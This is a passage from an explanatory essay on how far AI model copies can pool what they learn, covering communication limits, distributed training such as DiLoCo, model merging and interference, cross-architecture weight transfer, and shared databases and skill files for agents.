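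CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains how the languages convey information at such similar rates. A syllable carries 5 bits if it is one of 32 equally likely possibilities, and 8 bits if it is one of 256. The languages range between these two values. To convey 39 bits a second, speakers would need nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable, but only about five at 8 bits.

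A connection of one gigabit per second is about 26 million times as fast as speech. Hinton's comparison is sound as a comparison of how much data people and machines can send. He could have chosen a larger number, since a full copy of a trillion-weight model is 16 trillion bits.

But these bits don't measure knowledge. The figure for speech measures how hard it is to predict the next syllable, so a person reading random syllables aloud at normal speed would convey more bits per second than a good lecturer. Similarly, a file of a trillion random weights is as large as a trained model with as many weights, but it contains no knowledge.

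Much of a trained model's file isn't knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits of facts per weight, so facts can make up only about an eighth of a file that stores each weight in 16 bits. SparseRL-Sync sends a hundredth as many bits as the full file, and the receiver ends up with exactly the same model, so the other 99% would have added nothing new. *Train High, Ship Low* does lose some information, but it reports comparable accuracy with 62 times less data than the full adapter.

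An update can also be far larger than the experience behind it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at mathematical problems, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The marks contain at most 1,000 bits, while PULSE's average update of 108 megabytes contains 864 million. A receiver with the same starting weights, problems and attempts could work out the update from the marks, but it would have to repeat the training calculations. Most of the bits in the update save the receiver that work and add no information about mathematics.

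Machines still have a great advantage. A student who hears that an answer was right may have to practise for weeks before doing such problems reliably, while a copy that receives the new weights can do them straight away. But Hinton's ratio of ten million or ten billion to one doesn't measure how much faster machines learn, because a sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. "Keep the wire to the top electrode short" contains far fewer bits than a software update, yet it could have saved a laser laboratory months.

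### Whether all the copies can know something at once

When Hinton says that all the other models know what one has learned, he may mean only that each has received it, which isn't always enough. If a country's driverless cars had to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, each car would need both the new rule and a guarantee that the other cars were about to follow it.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies what groups of computers can know. Roughly, a computer knows a fact if everything it has received and observed guarantees that the fact is true. A group has *common knowledge* of a fact if every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end.

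An old puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either one will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack yet. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives, but B doesn't know whether A received it, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always need another level before they can attack.

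A cleverer plan wouldn't help. Suppose some plan worked, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages it needs to succeed. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the message never arrives. The plan would therefore succeed with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The only exception would be a plan that needs no messages, but the generals had no plan to attack before they communicated.

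The problem remains even if every message gets through, as long as the delivery time is uncertain. In another example, one machine, R2, sends a message to another, D2. Both know that it will arrive either immediately or after a fixed delay, say a tenth of a second.

R2 can't be sure D2 has the message until a tenth of a second after sending it. D2 can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait a tenth of a second after receiving it to be sure R2 knows it arrived. R2 has to allow for a late arrival, so it can't be sure D2 has finished waiting until two tenths of a second after sending the message. Every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another tenth of a second. Common knowledge needs infinitely many levels, so the machines never reach it.

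Uncertainty about the delay causes this, and a fixed delay would not. If the message always took exactly a tenth of a second, the machines would have common knowledge as soon as that time had passed. They would also have it if they shared a perfect clock and R2 included the sending time in the message. But real clocks differ slightly and delivery times vary. Halpern and Moses proved that machines can't gain new common knowledge under these conditions. Strictly speaking, the same is true of people, because listeners don't all take in an announcement at exactly the same instant.

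People and computers coordinate all the time anyway, because they rarely need perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can reach:

- Everyone learns the fact within a certain interval, such as a tenth of a second. This works if a broadcast reaches all the receivers within that interval of one another.
- Everyone learns it eventually. This works if every message arrives in the end, even without a limit on how long it takes.
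- Everyone knows it at a stated time on their own clock. The driverless cars could receive the new rule days in advance, with an instruction to switch at 3 a.m.

The third form would probably be good enough for the cars if their clocks agreed to within a fraction of a second and the roads were empty for a few minutes around the change. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead redefines common knowledge so that much of the usual reasoning about it still works when people or machines learn things at different times.

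All three forms need messages that are certain to arrive. If the messenger can disappear, the generals can't even guarantee that when one attacks, the other will eventually follow. They can make this very likely by sending enough messengers, and engineers often accept a high probability instead of a guarantee too.

None of this matters for most of what Hinton and Harari describe. An AI doctor can prescribe a new medicine correctly without knowing whether a colleague in another country has heard of it. The result limits machines that have to act in step, such as the cars, or databases that must record the same payment in two places.

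### What happens when a link fails

A network of AI doctors would face a different problem if someone corrected a dose while a cable was broken. Suppose the network has one server in Paris and one in Sydney, and the Paris server receives the correction but can't pass it on. A patient in Sydney then asks for the dose. If the Sydney server replies immediately, it may give the old dose. If it waits to check with Paris, the patient may go hours without an answer.

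In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that no design can avoid this choice, a result now known as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. *Consistency* means that the servers respond as though there were only one up-to-date copy of the data. *Availability* means that every request eventually gets a response. A *partition* is a failure that divides the servers into groups that can't communicate. When a partition happens, a system has to give up either consistency or availability.

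*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) gives a short proof. While the link is down, the Sydney server receives no messages from Paris, whether Paris has changed the dose to 5 milligrams or to 10. No program in Sydney can distinguish the two cases, so none can guarantee the right answer.

A very slow link has the same effect as a broken one. If a message can take any length of time to arrive, Sydney can't tell whether Paris has sent nothing or a correction is still on its way. It has to either reply without knowing or keep the patient waiting.

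The theorem applies only to information that can change. Gilbert and Lynch give the digits of pi as an example of something servers can provide without coordination. French grammar changes so slowly that a model cut off from the network for a week would still conjugate *prendre* correctly. But its information about drug warnings, prices and the free space on Hayek's cargo ships could be out of date.

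Engineers choose between consistency and availability according to how serious a mistake would be. Google's Chubby, a service that helps its other systems agree on shared information, always puts consistency first and answers as quickly as the network allows. A web cache, which keeps copies of pages close to their readers, puts availability first, so it will show an old page rather than none. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that researchers knew of this trade-off in the 1970s, long before it was named.

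A large system can also make different choices for different parts. While the cable was down, the Sydney server could keep answering questions about anatomy but refuse to give any dose it couldn't check with Paris.

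## Whether copies can learn separately and pool the results

Copies that average their changes after every training step match a single model exactly. But at each step, every copy has to send an update as large as the model, and all of them have to wait for the slowest. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which reduces this communication by having the copies train alone for many steps before they pool their changes.

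### How DiLoCo works

A round of DiLoCo has five steps:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy trains on its own part of the data for a fixed number of steps, from a few dozen to several hundred.
3. Each copy subtracts the starting weights from its new weights and sends the difference.
4. A program averages the differences.
5. An *outer optimizer* uses the average to change the shared starting weights, and the copies begin the next round from the result.

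The simplest outer optimizer just adds the average, which is Hinton's rule. DiLoCo's also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, called momentum. In simplified form:

momentum = m × previous momentum + average change

new shared weights = old shared weights + s × momentum

The engineers choose the constants m and s. If m is 0 and s is 1, the formula reduces to plain averaging, but momentum gave much better models in the DiLoCo experiments.

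In the taxi network, the weight starts at 2 and the true price is 4 dollars per kilometre. One copy trains twice on its 3-kilometre ride and reaches 2.344. The other trains twice on its 5-kilometre ride and reaches 2.875. Their changes are +0.344 and +0.875, which average +0.609. There is no earlier momentum, so with s at 1 both copies start the next round at 2.609.

In the second round, the changes average +0.424. Plain averaging would bring the weight to 3.03. If m is 0.5, adding half of the previous round's 0.609 to the new average brings the weight to 3.34.

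Even here, training separately gives a worse result. If the copies had averaged after every step, the first round would have ended at 2.622 instead of 2.609. With ten steps per round and no momentum, the difference is larger, 3.69 against 3.55.

### Eight copies in place of one

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version that doesn't make the copies wait for each other. It divides the weights into 24 pieces. At each training step, every copy sends one piece to a central program and keeps training while the piece is being sent. The central program can combine a piece as soon as one copy's version arrives, though it waits briefly for others if there is time. Copies that have processed more text count for more in the average.

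The copies are therefore rarely identical. The team chose this deliberately, and compares it to the choice in the CAP theorem between up-to-date answers and a system that keeps running. Conventional training requires every chip to use the same weights, so a single failure can stop all of them. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight copies, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue without the failed chips.

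The team used this looser arrangement to train models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, using eight copies each time, and the results matched conventionally trained models of the same size. In a longer run on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for its conventional counterpart. With the simulated failures switched on, the model trained with eight copies scored 69.8% and 58.6%.

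The method also works over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. Connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second and the new method needed 0.84. The announcement gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training, but no separate score for the 12-billion-weight model.

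This is good evidence for Hinton's account of training, because each copy processed text that the others didn't, and the pooled model was about as good as a single model that had processed all of it.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) loosens the agreement between copies further. In one version, copies average with a randomly chosen partner instead of with everyone. Each exchange roughly halves the squared distance between the copies and their overall average. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the disagreement stays below a limit proportional to the number of steps the copies train alone. In tests with models of up to about a billion weights, the copies learned about as well as DiLoCo's and spent less time waiting.

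### More copies and longer separations

Hinton imagined 10,000 copies, but Google's closest match to conventional training used eight. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 copies of a small model with 178 million weights. Total training stayed the same, so each copy got less data when there were more copies. Conventional training reached a loss of 2.881, and a lower loss means the model predicts text better.

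| Copies | Loss with DiLoCo | Loss with IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

A loss of 2.881 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5.6%, and a loss of 3.355 means about 3.5%. With 128 copies, each copy bases a training step on only about 4,100 tokens, so its changes depend heavily on which passages it gets.

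The averaged change to a table of weights combines many patterns, and a few strong ones usually dominate. An improved method, IsoLoCo, gives every pattern the same strength. This removes much of the damage, but 128 copies still do clearly worse than conventional training.

The pooled model was also worse when the copies trained separately for longer. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 when they pooled their changes every 30 steps to 3.008 when they pooled them every 240 steps.

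The problem seems to shrink as models grow. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher than that of conventional training for a model with 178 million weights, and 1.6% higher for one with 512 million. This fits Google's finding of no clear gap at 2 billion weights and above. These results don't show that thousands of copies would work, even with a very large model.

Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They used eight copies to train a 550-million-weight chatbot. On a broad set of tests after basic training, it scored 0.179, against 0.207 for a conventionally trained version. The gap widened when they fine-tuned both models for conversation. On a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, the conventional model got 33% right and the DiLoCo model 24.7%, no better than guessing. Doing the later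 training conventionally didn't help.

They concluded that training apart had permanently damaged the model's internal organization. Google's team disputes this. After further training, its own 5-billion-weight model from eight copies did better than its conventional counterpart on mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%) and somewhat worse on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%). The team notes that Acker's model was already behind after basic training, and thinks later training failed to close the gap. Acker's model was also smaller, and its copies trained alone for 100 steps at a time during basic training, compared with 24 for Google's. The result suggests that DiLoCo can fail in a small model, but is weaker evidence that it must fail in a large one.

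### When copies learn different things

The copies in these experiments learned the same task from similar data, each using a different share of one large collection, so a change that helped one copy would usually help the others. Patel's company, however, would send its copies to do different jobs.

Suppose the taxi network has a second weight for the charge per suitcase, which starts at 0. One copy trains on rides without luggage and raises the price per kilometre from 2 to 4 dollars. The other trains on luggage bills and raises the suitcase charge from 0 to 1 dollar. If their owner averages the weights, the merged network keeps only half of each change, and its rates are 3 dollars per kilometre and 50 cents per suitcase. If the owner adds the changes instead, the network has the correct rates of 4 dollars per kilometre and 1 dollar per suitcase.

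Adding works because the copies changed different weights. Now suppose the second copy works in a city where a kilometre costs 1 dollar. The first copy raises the price by 2 dollars and the second lowers it by 1. Averaging the changes gives 2.50 dollars and adding them gives 3, so the merged network is wrong in both cities. Researchers call this kind of conflict *interference*. A larger network could store both prices and choose between them by city. But neither copy needed to learn to tell the cities apart, so merging them won't produce that ability.

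Averaging dilutes what each copy has learned, even in DiLoCo. Google's team found that the changes from different copies pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the average of eight changes is about a third as long as each one. The team therefore averages the directions and the lengths separately, which keeps the combined change at full size. This helped a lot with 16 copies.

Interference is harder to fix. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) calls it the main obstacle to merging models that trained on different kinds of data. TIES, a popular merging method, settles the kind of conflict that the OhmyNews critic raised. It discards each model's smallest changes, adds up the remaining changes to each weight to see whether the total is positive or negative, and averages only the changes with that sign. If the changes from the expensive city outweigh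 those from the cheap one, the merged network loses what was learned in the cheap city.

A single network can also lose earlier knowledge when it learns something new, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. This happened when Lu and colleagues' second set of facts overwrote much of the first. In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) taught networks one image task after another, beginning with 102 types of flower. After ten more tasks, several networks' accuracy on the flowers had fallen almost to zero, even though they used methods designed to prevent forgetting. One of the better methods saved ten pictures of each kind of object and kept training the network on them, which made training longer with every new task.

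### Merging specialists

Engineers often fine-tune copies of a model for different jobs and later merge them into one. Unlike DiLoCo's copies, these may be combined only once, after training ends.

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, measured how much skill the specialists lose when merged. They fine-tuned copies of an image model for eight tasks, such as recognizing cars, road signs and satellite pictures, and copies of a language model for seven tasks, such as answering questions. They then merged each group and tested the merged model on all of that group's tasks. For the image tests, they gave the merged model the right output layer for each task, so it didn't have to identify the task itself.

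| Specialists | Average score on their own tasks | After plain averaging | After merging with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 image models, long training | 89.9% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| 8 image models, stopped early | 87.9% | 64.5% | 74.7% |
| 7 language models, long training | 82.0% | 65.0% | 72.2% |
| 7 language models, stopped early | 81.3% | 62.8% | 77.0% |

With TIES, slightly worse specialists made a better merged model. Horoi and colleagues attribute this to what a model learns late in training. It learns common patterns early, and after that it changes mostly to fit a small number of difficult examples, such as unusual or wrongly labelled pictures. Those later changes are specific to one task and tend to conflict with the other specialists' changes.

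The knowledge lost in merging is therefore mostly about unusual cases. The hardest 30% of the training examples made up more than half of those that a specialist got right but the merged model got wrong. Leaving the difficult examples out of training made the merged models worse. If Harari's AI doctors each specialized in one field and were merged this way, rare diagnoses would probably be most at risk, and those are the ones another doctor is least likely to have learned already.

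Newer merging methods lose much less. The best reached 84.6% on the image tasks, about five points below the specialists. Results for language models are also mixed, and the average can hide large differences between skills. *ACE-Merging* (2026) combined specialists in mathematics, programming and answering questions in several languages, all based on Meta's Llama 3. The merged model achieved 102% of the programming specialist's score on one programming test. It kept 89% of the language specialist's score in Vietnamese but only 60% in Chinese.

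An owner can favour one skill by giving its specialist more weight in the merge, but this usually weakens other skills. *BYOL* (2026) merged a general model with a specialist in Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi. As the specialist's share rose from zero to 70%, the Chichewa score rose from 36.9 to 51.7. The English score peaked at 66.4 when the share was 30%, then gradually fell.

Some specialist models can be merged without loss. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapted five specialists, in following instructions, programming, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning, so that their changes would conflict less when merged. With Google's Gemma model and one of the merging methods, the merged model outscored every specialist in its own field. This is the strongest evidence that separate skills can be pooled in one set of weights, though each specialist needs extra work before the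 merge.

Instead of merging separately trained copies, developers can collect the data and train one model on all of it. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compared the two approaches for customer support. The merged specialists didn't match a single model trained on all the tasks, and adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three didn't raise the average score.

Patel's mega-Sundar could work that way too. Its copies could send back records of their work, and the company could train one model on all of them. That would probably preserve more of what the copies learned than merging them after months apart. But the company would have to pay for the training again, and it would still need permission to use the data.

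### Keeping each lesson separate

The flower experiment was part of an attempt to share skills without merging them. Ge and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California, called the problem SKILL, for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning. In their test, each of 102 programs, or *agents*, could learn a different image task and then send what it had learned to all the others. Together, the tasks covered 5,033 kinds of object and about two million training pictures.

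Every agent began with the same network of about 23 million weights, already trained to process ordinary photographs. The researchers froze these weights, so no agent could change them. An agent that learned to recognize flowers trained only a small add-on, which contained:

- a final layer that turns the frozen network's output into the name of a flower
- one adjustment for each of the frozen network's roughly 22,000 units, which adapts the network to the new pictures without changing its weights

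For the 102 types of flower, this comes to about 230,000 numbers, or 1% of the size of the frozen network. The agent also sent a statistical summary of its pictures, or a few of the pictures, so the others could tell when to use the add-on.

An agent compares a new picture with the summaries to guess which task it belongs to, then loads the add-on for that task and names the object. Learning about cars can't damage the flower add-on, because the two share no weights that training can change. If the agent picks the right add-on, that add-on performs exactly as well as when it was first trained, however many others the agent has added since.

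Sharing took very little time. USC's Viterbi School of Engineering reports that 102 agents learning one task each were 101.5 times as fast as one agent learning all of them, including communication time. By the end, every agent had all 102 add-ons. For separate recognition tasks, this comes close to what Hinton describes.

The weak point is choosing the right add-on. With 102 tasks, the agents chose correctly 87.1% of the time when they shared pictures and 84.9% when they shared statistical summaries. The paper's trend line for the summaries falls to about 35% at 500 tasks and reaches zero at around 800. Laurent Itti, who led the work, believed the approach could grow to thousands or millions of tasks. Accuracy need not follow a straight line, and more detailed summaries might help, but something would have to improve for the approach to reach that scale.

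The agents also lose much of the intended benefit of pooling. The shared network never learns, so it can't get better at processing pictures in general, however many tasks the agents master. Ge and colleagues found a few cases in which earlier tasks made a new one easier to learn, but an existing add-on doesn't improve when another arrives. If two agents had trained on different pictures of the same flowers, they would have two flower add-ons and no way to combine what they had learned into a better one. A question that needed knowledge from two tasks would also be difficult, because an agent uses one add-on at a time.

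Merging the add-ons would bring interference back. Horoi and colleagues merged adapters, which are similar to SKILL's add-ons. Their long-trained image adapters averaged 87.6% when each worked alone on its own task, but only 50.7% to 61.1% after merging, depending on the method. These results were worse than those from merging whole models.

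## Passing knowledge between models that are built differently

Merging usually combines copies of one original model, which still share a lot of structure. It doesn't work between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which have different architectures and started from different random weights.

### Why weights mean nothing outside their own network

As the two-weight taxi networks showed, averaging can fail even when two networks have the same architecture and behave identically. Swapping two units is enough to cause this. Network A takes in a number, x, and has two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output. Both use a common function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The first unit computes relu(x) and the second computes relu(−x). The network multiplies the first result by 1 and the second by −1, then adds them:

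output = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

If x is 5, the units produce 5 and 0, so the output is 5. If x is −5, they produce 0 and 5, so the output is −5.

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. It also returns x every time, but averaging its weights with A's, position by position, gives this:

| Weight | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first unit | 1 | −1 | 0 |
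| Input to second unit | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| First unit to output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second unit to output | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The averaged network returns 0 for every input. The first unit handles positive numbers in A and negative numbers in B, so averaging combines weights that do different jobs.

Nothing in training favours one order of units over another. The number of possible orders for a layer of 1,000 units is 2,568 digits long, and the network behaves the same way in all of them. Copies of one model inherit the same order, which is a large part of why averaging them can work.

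Researchers have developed alignment methods to undo such differences before averaging. Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method, searches for the order of one network's units that best matches the other's. Here it would swap B's units, making the average identical to A.

Reordering can't fix differences in scale. The two-weight taxi networks differ in this way, with weights of 1 and 4 in one and 8 and 0.5 in the other. Differences in size are a bigger problem. A network C might also return x, but compute relu(x) in two separate units, each with an output weight of 0.5, and relu(−x) in a third. No ordering of its three units lines up with A's two.

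*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that alignment methods largely assume models with the same or compatible layouts. But real model families differ in the number of layers, the width of those layers and their internal design, all at once. Even when two layers do the same job, they may represent information in different coordinates, much as two maps of one city may use different grids. When engineers combine several unlike models, the quirks of each can also add up instead of cancelling out.

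### Filling a new model from 141 old ones

In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA set up a demanding test of whether knowledge can be transferred between architectures. They collected 141 trained language models from 32 architecture families to serve as donors, and designed a target model with 119.6 million weights whose dimensions matched no donor's. The task was to write a program that would fill in the target's weights without training the target or using any training text. The program could read the donors' weights and run the donors to get their predictions.

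The researchers scored each attempt on 200 web texts in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text (about one letter) using the model's predictions. Better predictions give a lower score.

| How the program set the target's weights | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Copied slices of weights from two donors, GPT-2 and Mamba | 4.68 |
| Left them random | 3.39 |
| Stored how common each token is, according to GPT-2 | 2.52 |
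| Stored which token tends to follow which | 2.13 |
| Did the same, averaged over 24 short contexts | 1.93 |
| Best method after nearly 12 days | 1.899 |
| For comparison, a conventionally trained GPT-2 of similar size | about 1.0 |

The target model performed worse with copied weights than with random ones. A random network gives every token a roughly equal probability, but the copied slices apparently made the target assign higher probabilities to the wrong tokens. Other direct transfers of donor weights, such as copying GPT-2's table of token representations or transplanting whole blocks from models with a partly similar design, also lowered performance.

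The best method instead used the donors' predictions. It placed each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary after each of 28 short contexts, such as a comma or the word "the", and recorded which tokens the donors predicted would come next. Averaging the results produced a table with about 2.5 billion entries. The program compressed this table and stored it in the target's first and last layers, which together contain about 67 million weights, more than half of the model.

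The transfer therefore consisted mostly of a table of which word follows which. Such a table can show that "York" often comes after "New", but a model relying on it to continue "The capital of France is" has to predict the next word mostly from "is" alone. Later edits made the layers in between contribute a little, including one edit that used a compressed piece of GPT-2's weights at less than 1% strength. Together, all these edits improved the score only from about 1.906 to 1.899.

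Zhang and colleagues calculate that the best method closed 62% of the gap between a random model and a trained one. That percentage makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. By a rough calculation, a random model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 50,000, this method typically gives it about 1 in 400, and the trained model gives it about 1 in 25.

The programs also competed on the same 200 texts used for the final score, so some late improvements may work only on those texts. The last improvement lowered the score by 0.0000003, while running the same program on a different type of chip can change the third decimal place. The drop from 3.39 to about 1.9 is much too big to explain that way.

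A shared vocabulary mattered a great deal. The best method used only six of the 141 donors, and all six divide text into tokens the same way GPT-2 does. A table built from Pythia, a model with a different vocabulary, gave worse results.

These methods were found by 13 AI workers, which were coding programs running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. Nobody assigned them tasks. Each worker published its results, failures, ideas and code in Agora, a shared record that the others could search and build on. The best program built on 145 contributions from 15 accounts, including all 13 workers. Workers also checked one another's results 165 times and reported no failed checks.

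While the workers were failing to copy weights between unlike models, they were passing methods to one another in writing, even though they ran on models from two different companies. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell how much the sharing helped, because they didn't run a matched group of workers without it. The timing suggests that the sharing may not have been decisive. About 98% of the improvement came from the first 18 scored attempts, all on the first day, before eight of the workers had started. The researchers also stepped in later, when too many workers were refining the same idea, by adding views of neglected ideas to Agora and telling those eight workers to look at them first.

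### Partial successes with weights

Other researchers have moved some knowledge through weights, under easier conditions. In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) match units in two models by function. They feed the same texts to both models and record how strongly each unit responds. Units that tend to respond to the same texts probably do similar work.

The method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to move goods from many sources to many destinations. It describes each unit in the target as a mixture of units in the source, so units don't have to match one to one. This kind of matching could link the first unit of network A to both units in C that compute relu(x). The program then moves some of the target's weights part of the way towards the corresponding mixture. Moving them 5% to 15% of the way worked best.

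One test transferred knowledge from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to a Malay model with 1 billion. The Malay model's score on humanities questions in Malay rose from 42.3% to 46.2% without further training, and to 48.8% with some. For a different pair of models, the average score on three medical tests stayed at about 46% without further training and rose to 47.9% with it.

Cui and colleagues report that the method did better than ordinary fine-tuning or distillation. But much of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the larger model's extra knowledge. After training, the Malay model scored 47.7% on the humanities questions when the source had only 1 billion weights, and 49.2% when it had 32 billion.

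Chen and colleagues developed a method called HeteroFusion, which translates the adapters that engineers train for particular tasks. It pairs adapters that sit in corresponding parts of the two models, and a separate small network learns to convert one into changes to the other. They used it to move skills from Alibaba's Qwen to Meta's Llama. The tasks involved finding names, relationships and other details in text, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

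| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama, trained on 300 examples per task | 67.6 |
| Llama, with the same examples and Qwen's translated adapters | 71.4 |
| Llama, fully trained on each task separately | 78.4 |
| Qwen, fully trained on each task separately | 84.4 |

The translated adapters gained about a third of what full training would have added. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from one of the six test datasets, and the translation made results slightly worse on two of the others. The method also needs the 300 examples to learn the translation.

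Reusing weights is easier when engineers plan for it. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company built a model with 250 billion weights partly from an earlier one with 102 billion. The new model processes long texts differently, but Upstage deliberately kept the same vocabulary, number of layers and layer width. It could therefore copy the 5.69 billion weights that still fitted, or 2.3% of the new model, and start the rest at random values.

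Upstage measured the benefit of the copied weights on a 200-billion-weight version of the design. The model needed 12.6 billion tokens of training to reach a certain accuracy in predicting text when it started with those weights, compared with 21.5 billion when it started from scratch.

This is good evidence that the copied weights contained something useful, since the two runs differed only in their starting weights. The practical saving may be small, because the 8.9 billion tokens saved are less than a thousandth of the roughly 12 trillion that Upstage used to train the full model. The advantage was still growing when the comparison ended, so it might have become larger, but the report doesn't include a full training run of both versions.

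### Translating internal states

Models can avoid the problem of matching weights by exchanging the results of their calculations. When a transformer reads a text, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token. The model uses the *key* to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the *value* contains the information to pass on to them. The model stores these lists in its key-value cache so it doesn't have to compute them again.

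A model can't use another model's cache if their layers or coordinates differ, so engineers train a small network to translate it. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a translator that converts one model's cache and blends it with the receiver's own. Across various tasks and pairs of models, this gave better results and was more efficient than having the models exchange text. The sending model doesn't have to write out a message one token at a time, and the receiver gets details that a short message would leave out.

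The blending may be important, because replacing the smaller Qwen3 model's states entirely made it worse in the earlier test.

An internal state takes up far more space than the text it represents. Upstage's earlier model, for example, has 48 layers, and each caches 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. That makes 98,304 numbers per token, or about 1.6 million bits if each number takes 16 bits, while the token itself can be sent as an 18-bit code. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the cache for a 1,000-token message would take about 1.6 seconds to send, and the text about 18 microseconds. Exchanging caches therefore makes most sense for models in the same data centre.

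Each pair of unlike models also needs its own translator in each direction. Ten models would need 90, or 20 if each one translated to and from a common format. A company that releases a new model has to train new translators for it. And the receiving model keeps none of what it received once the conversation ends.

### Why a shared database comes closest to instant

Models that are built differently can share knowledge as text. If a hospital in Lagos adds a drug warning to a database that AI doctors consult, any model that looks up the drug can read it, regardless of who built the model or how large it is. The delay is a fraction of a second to fetch the page, plus the time the model takes to read it.

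This comes closer to sharing knowledge "immediately," in Kurzweil's word, than any method that changes weights. It also makes mistakes easier to correct, because someone can delete a wrong warning from a database. Robots can share some knowledge in the same way, as they did through RoboBrain.

But a model that can only look a fact up must first recognize when to do so. If a patient comes in with a rash, a model that learned about the drug's side effects in training may identify the drug as a possible cause straight away, while one that relies on the database may never check it.

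A model also has to reread the text every time it needs it. If a million conversations each require the same 5,000-token set of instructions, the models have to process 5 billion tokens of instructions. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a way to avoid this rereading by generating worked examples from the instructions and training an adapter on them. However, an adapter fits only the model it was made for, so this method gives up the main advantage of text, which is that different models can read it.

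The database can also contain only what somebody has managed to write down, and neither Polanyi's rule for cyclists nor Patel's notes for saxophone students could replace practice.

### Do written skills help?

Companies now try to pass on practical know-how through *skill files*, folders of instructions for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). A file might explain how to fill in a type of tax form or which checks to run on a scientific measurement.

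*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes how agents load these files in stages. An agent first sees only each skill's name and a short description, about 100 tokens in all. If a description seems relevant, the agent reads the full instructions, which should be under 5,000 tokens, and opens extra files as needed.

In the largest test so far, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 87 tasks with and without relevant skill files chosen by people. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate was 33.9% without the files and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

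The files made up for a large difference between models. They raised MiniMax M3's success rate from 29.7% to 53.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's rate without them in the same software (51.5%). The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Li and colleagues think the files help most with specialized procedures that were rare in the models' training data.

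Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that, despite the average, agents did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. They also argue that a person who picks the right files for an agent has already done the hardest part of the work.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured what happens when the agent has to do that part itself. They used 84 of the same tasks and a collection of about 34,000 skill files from the internet. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

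| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The right files, with an order to read them all | 55.4% |
| The right files, to read if it chose | 51.2% |
| The right files mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the right files | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the right files | 38.4% |
| No files | 35.4% |

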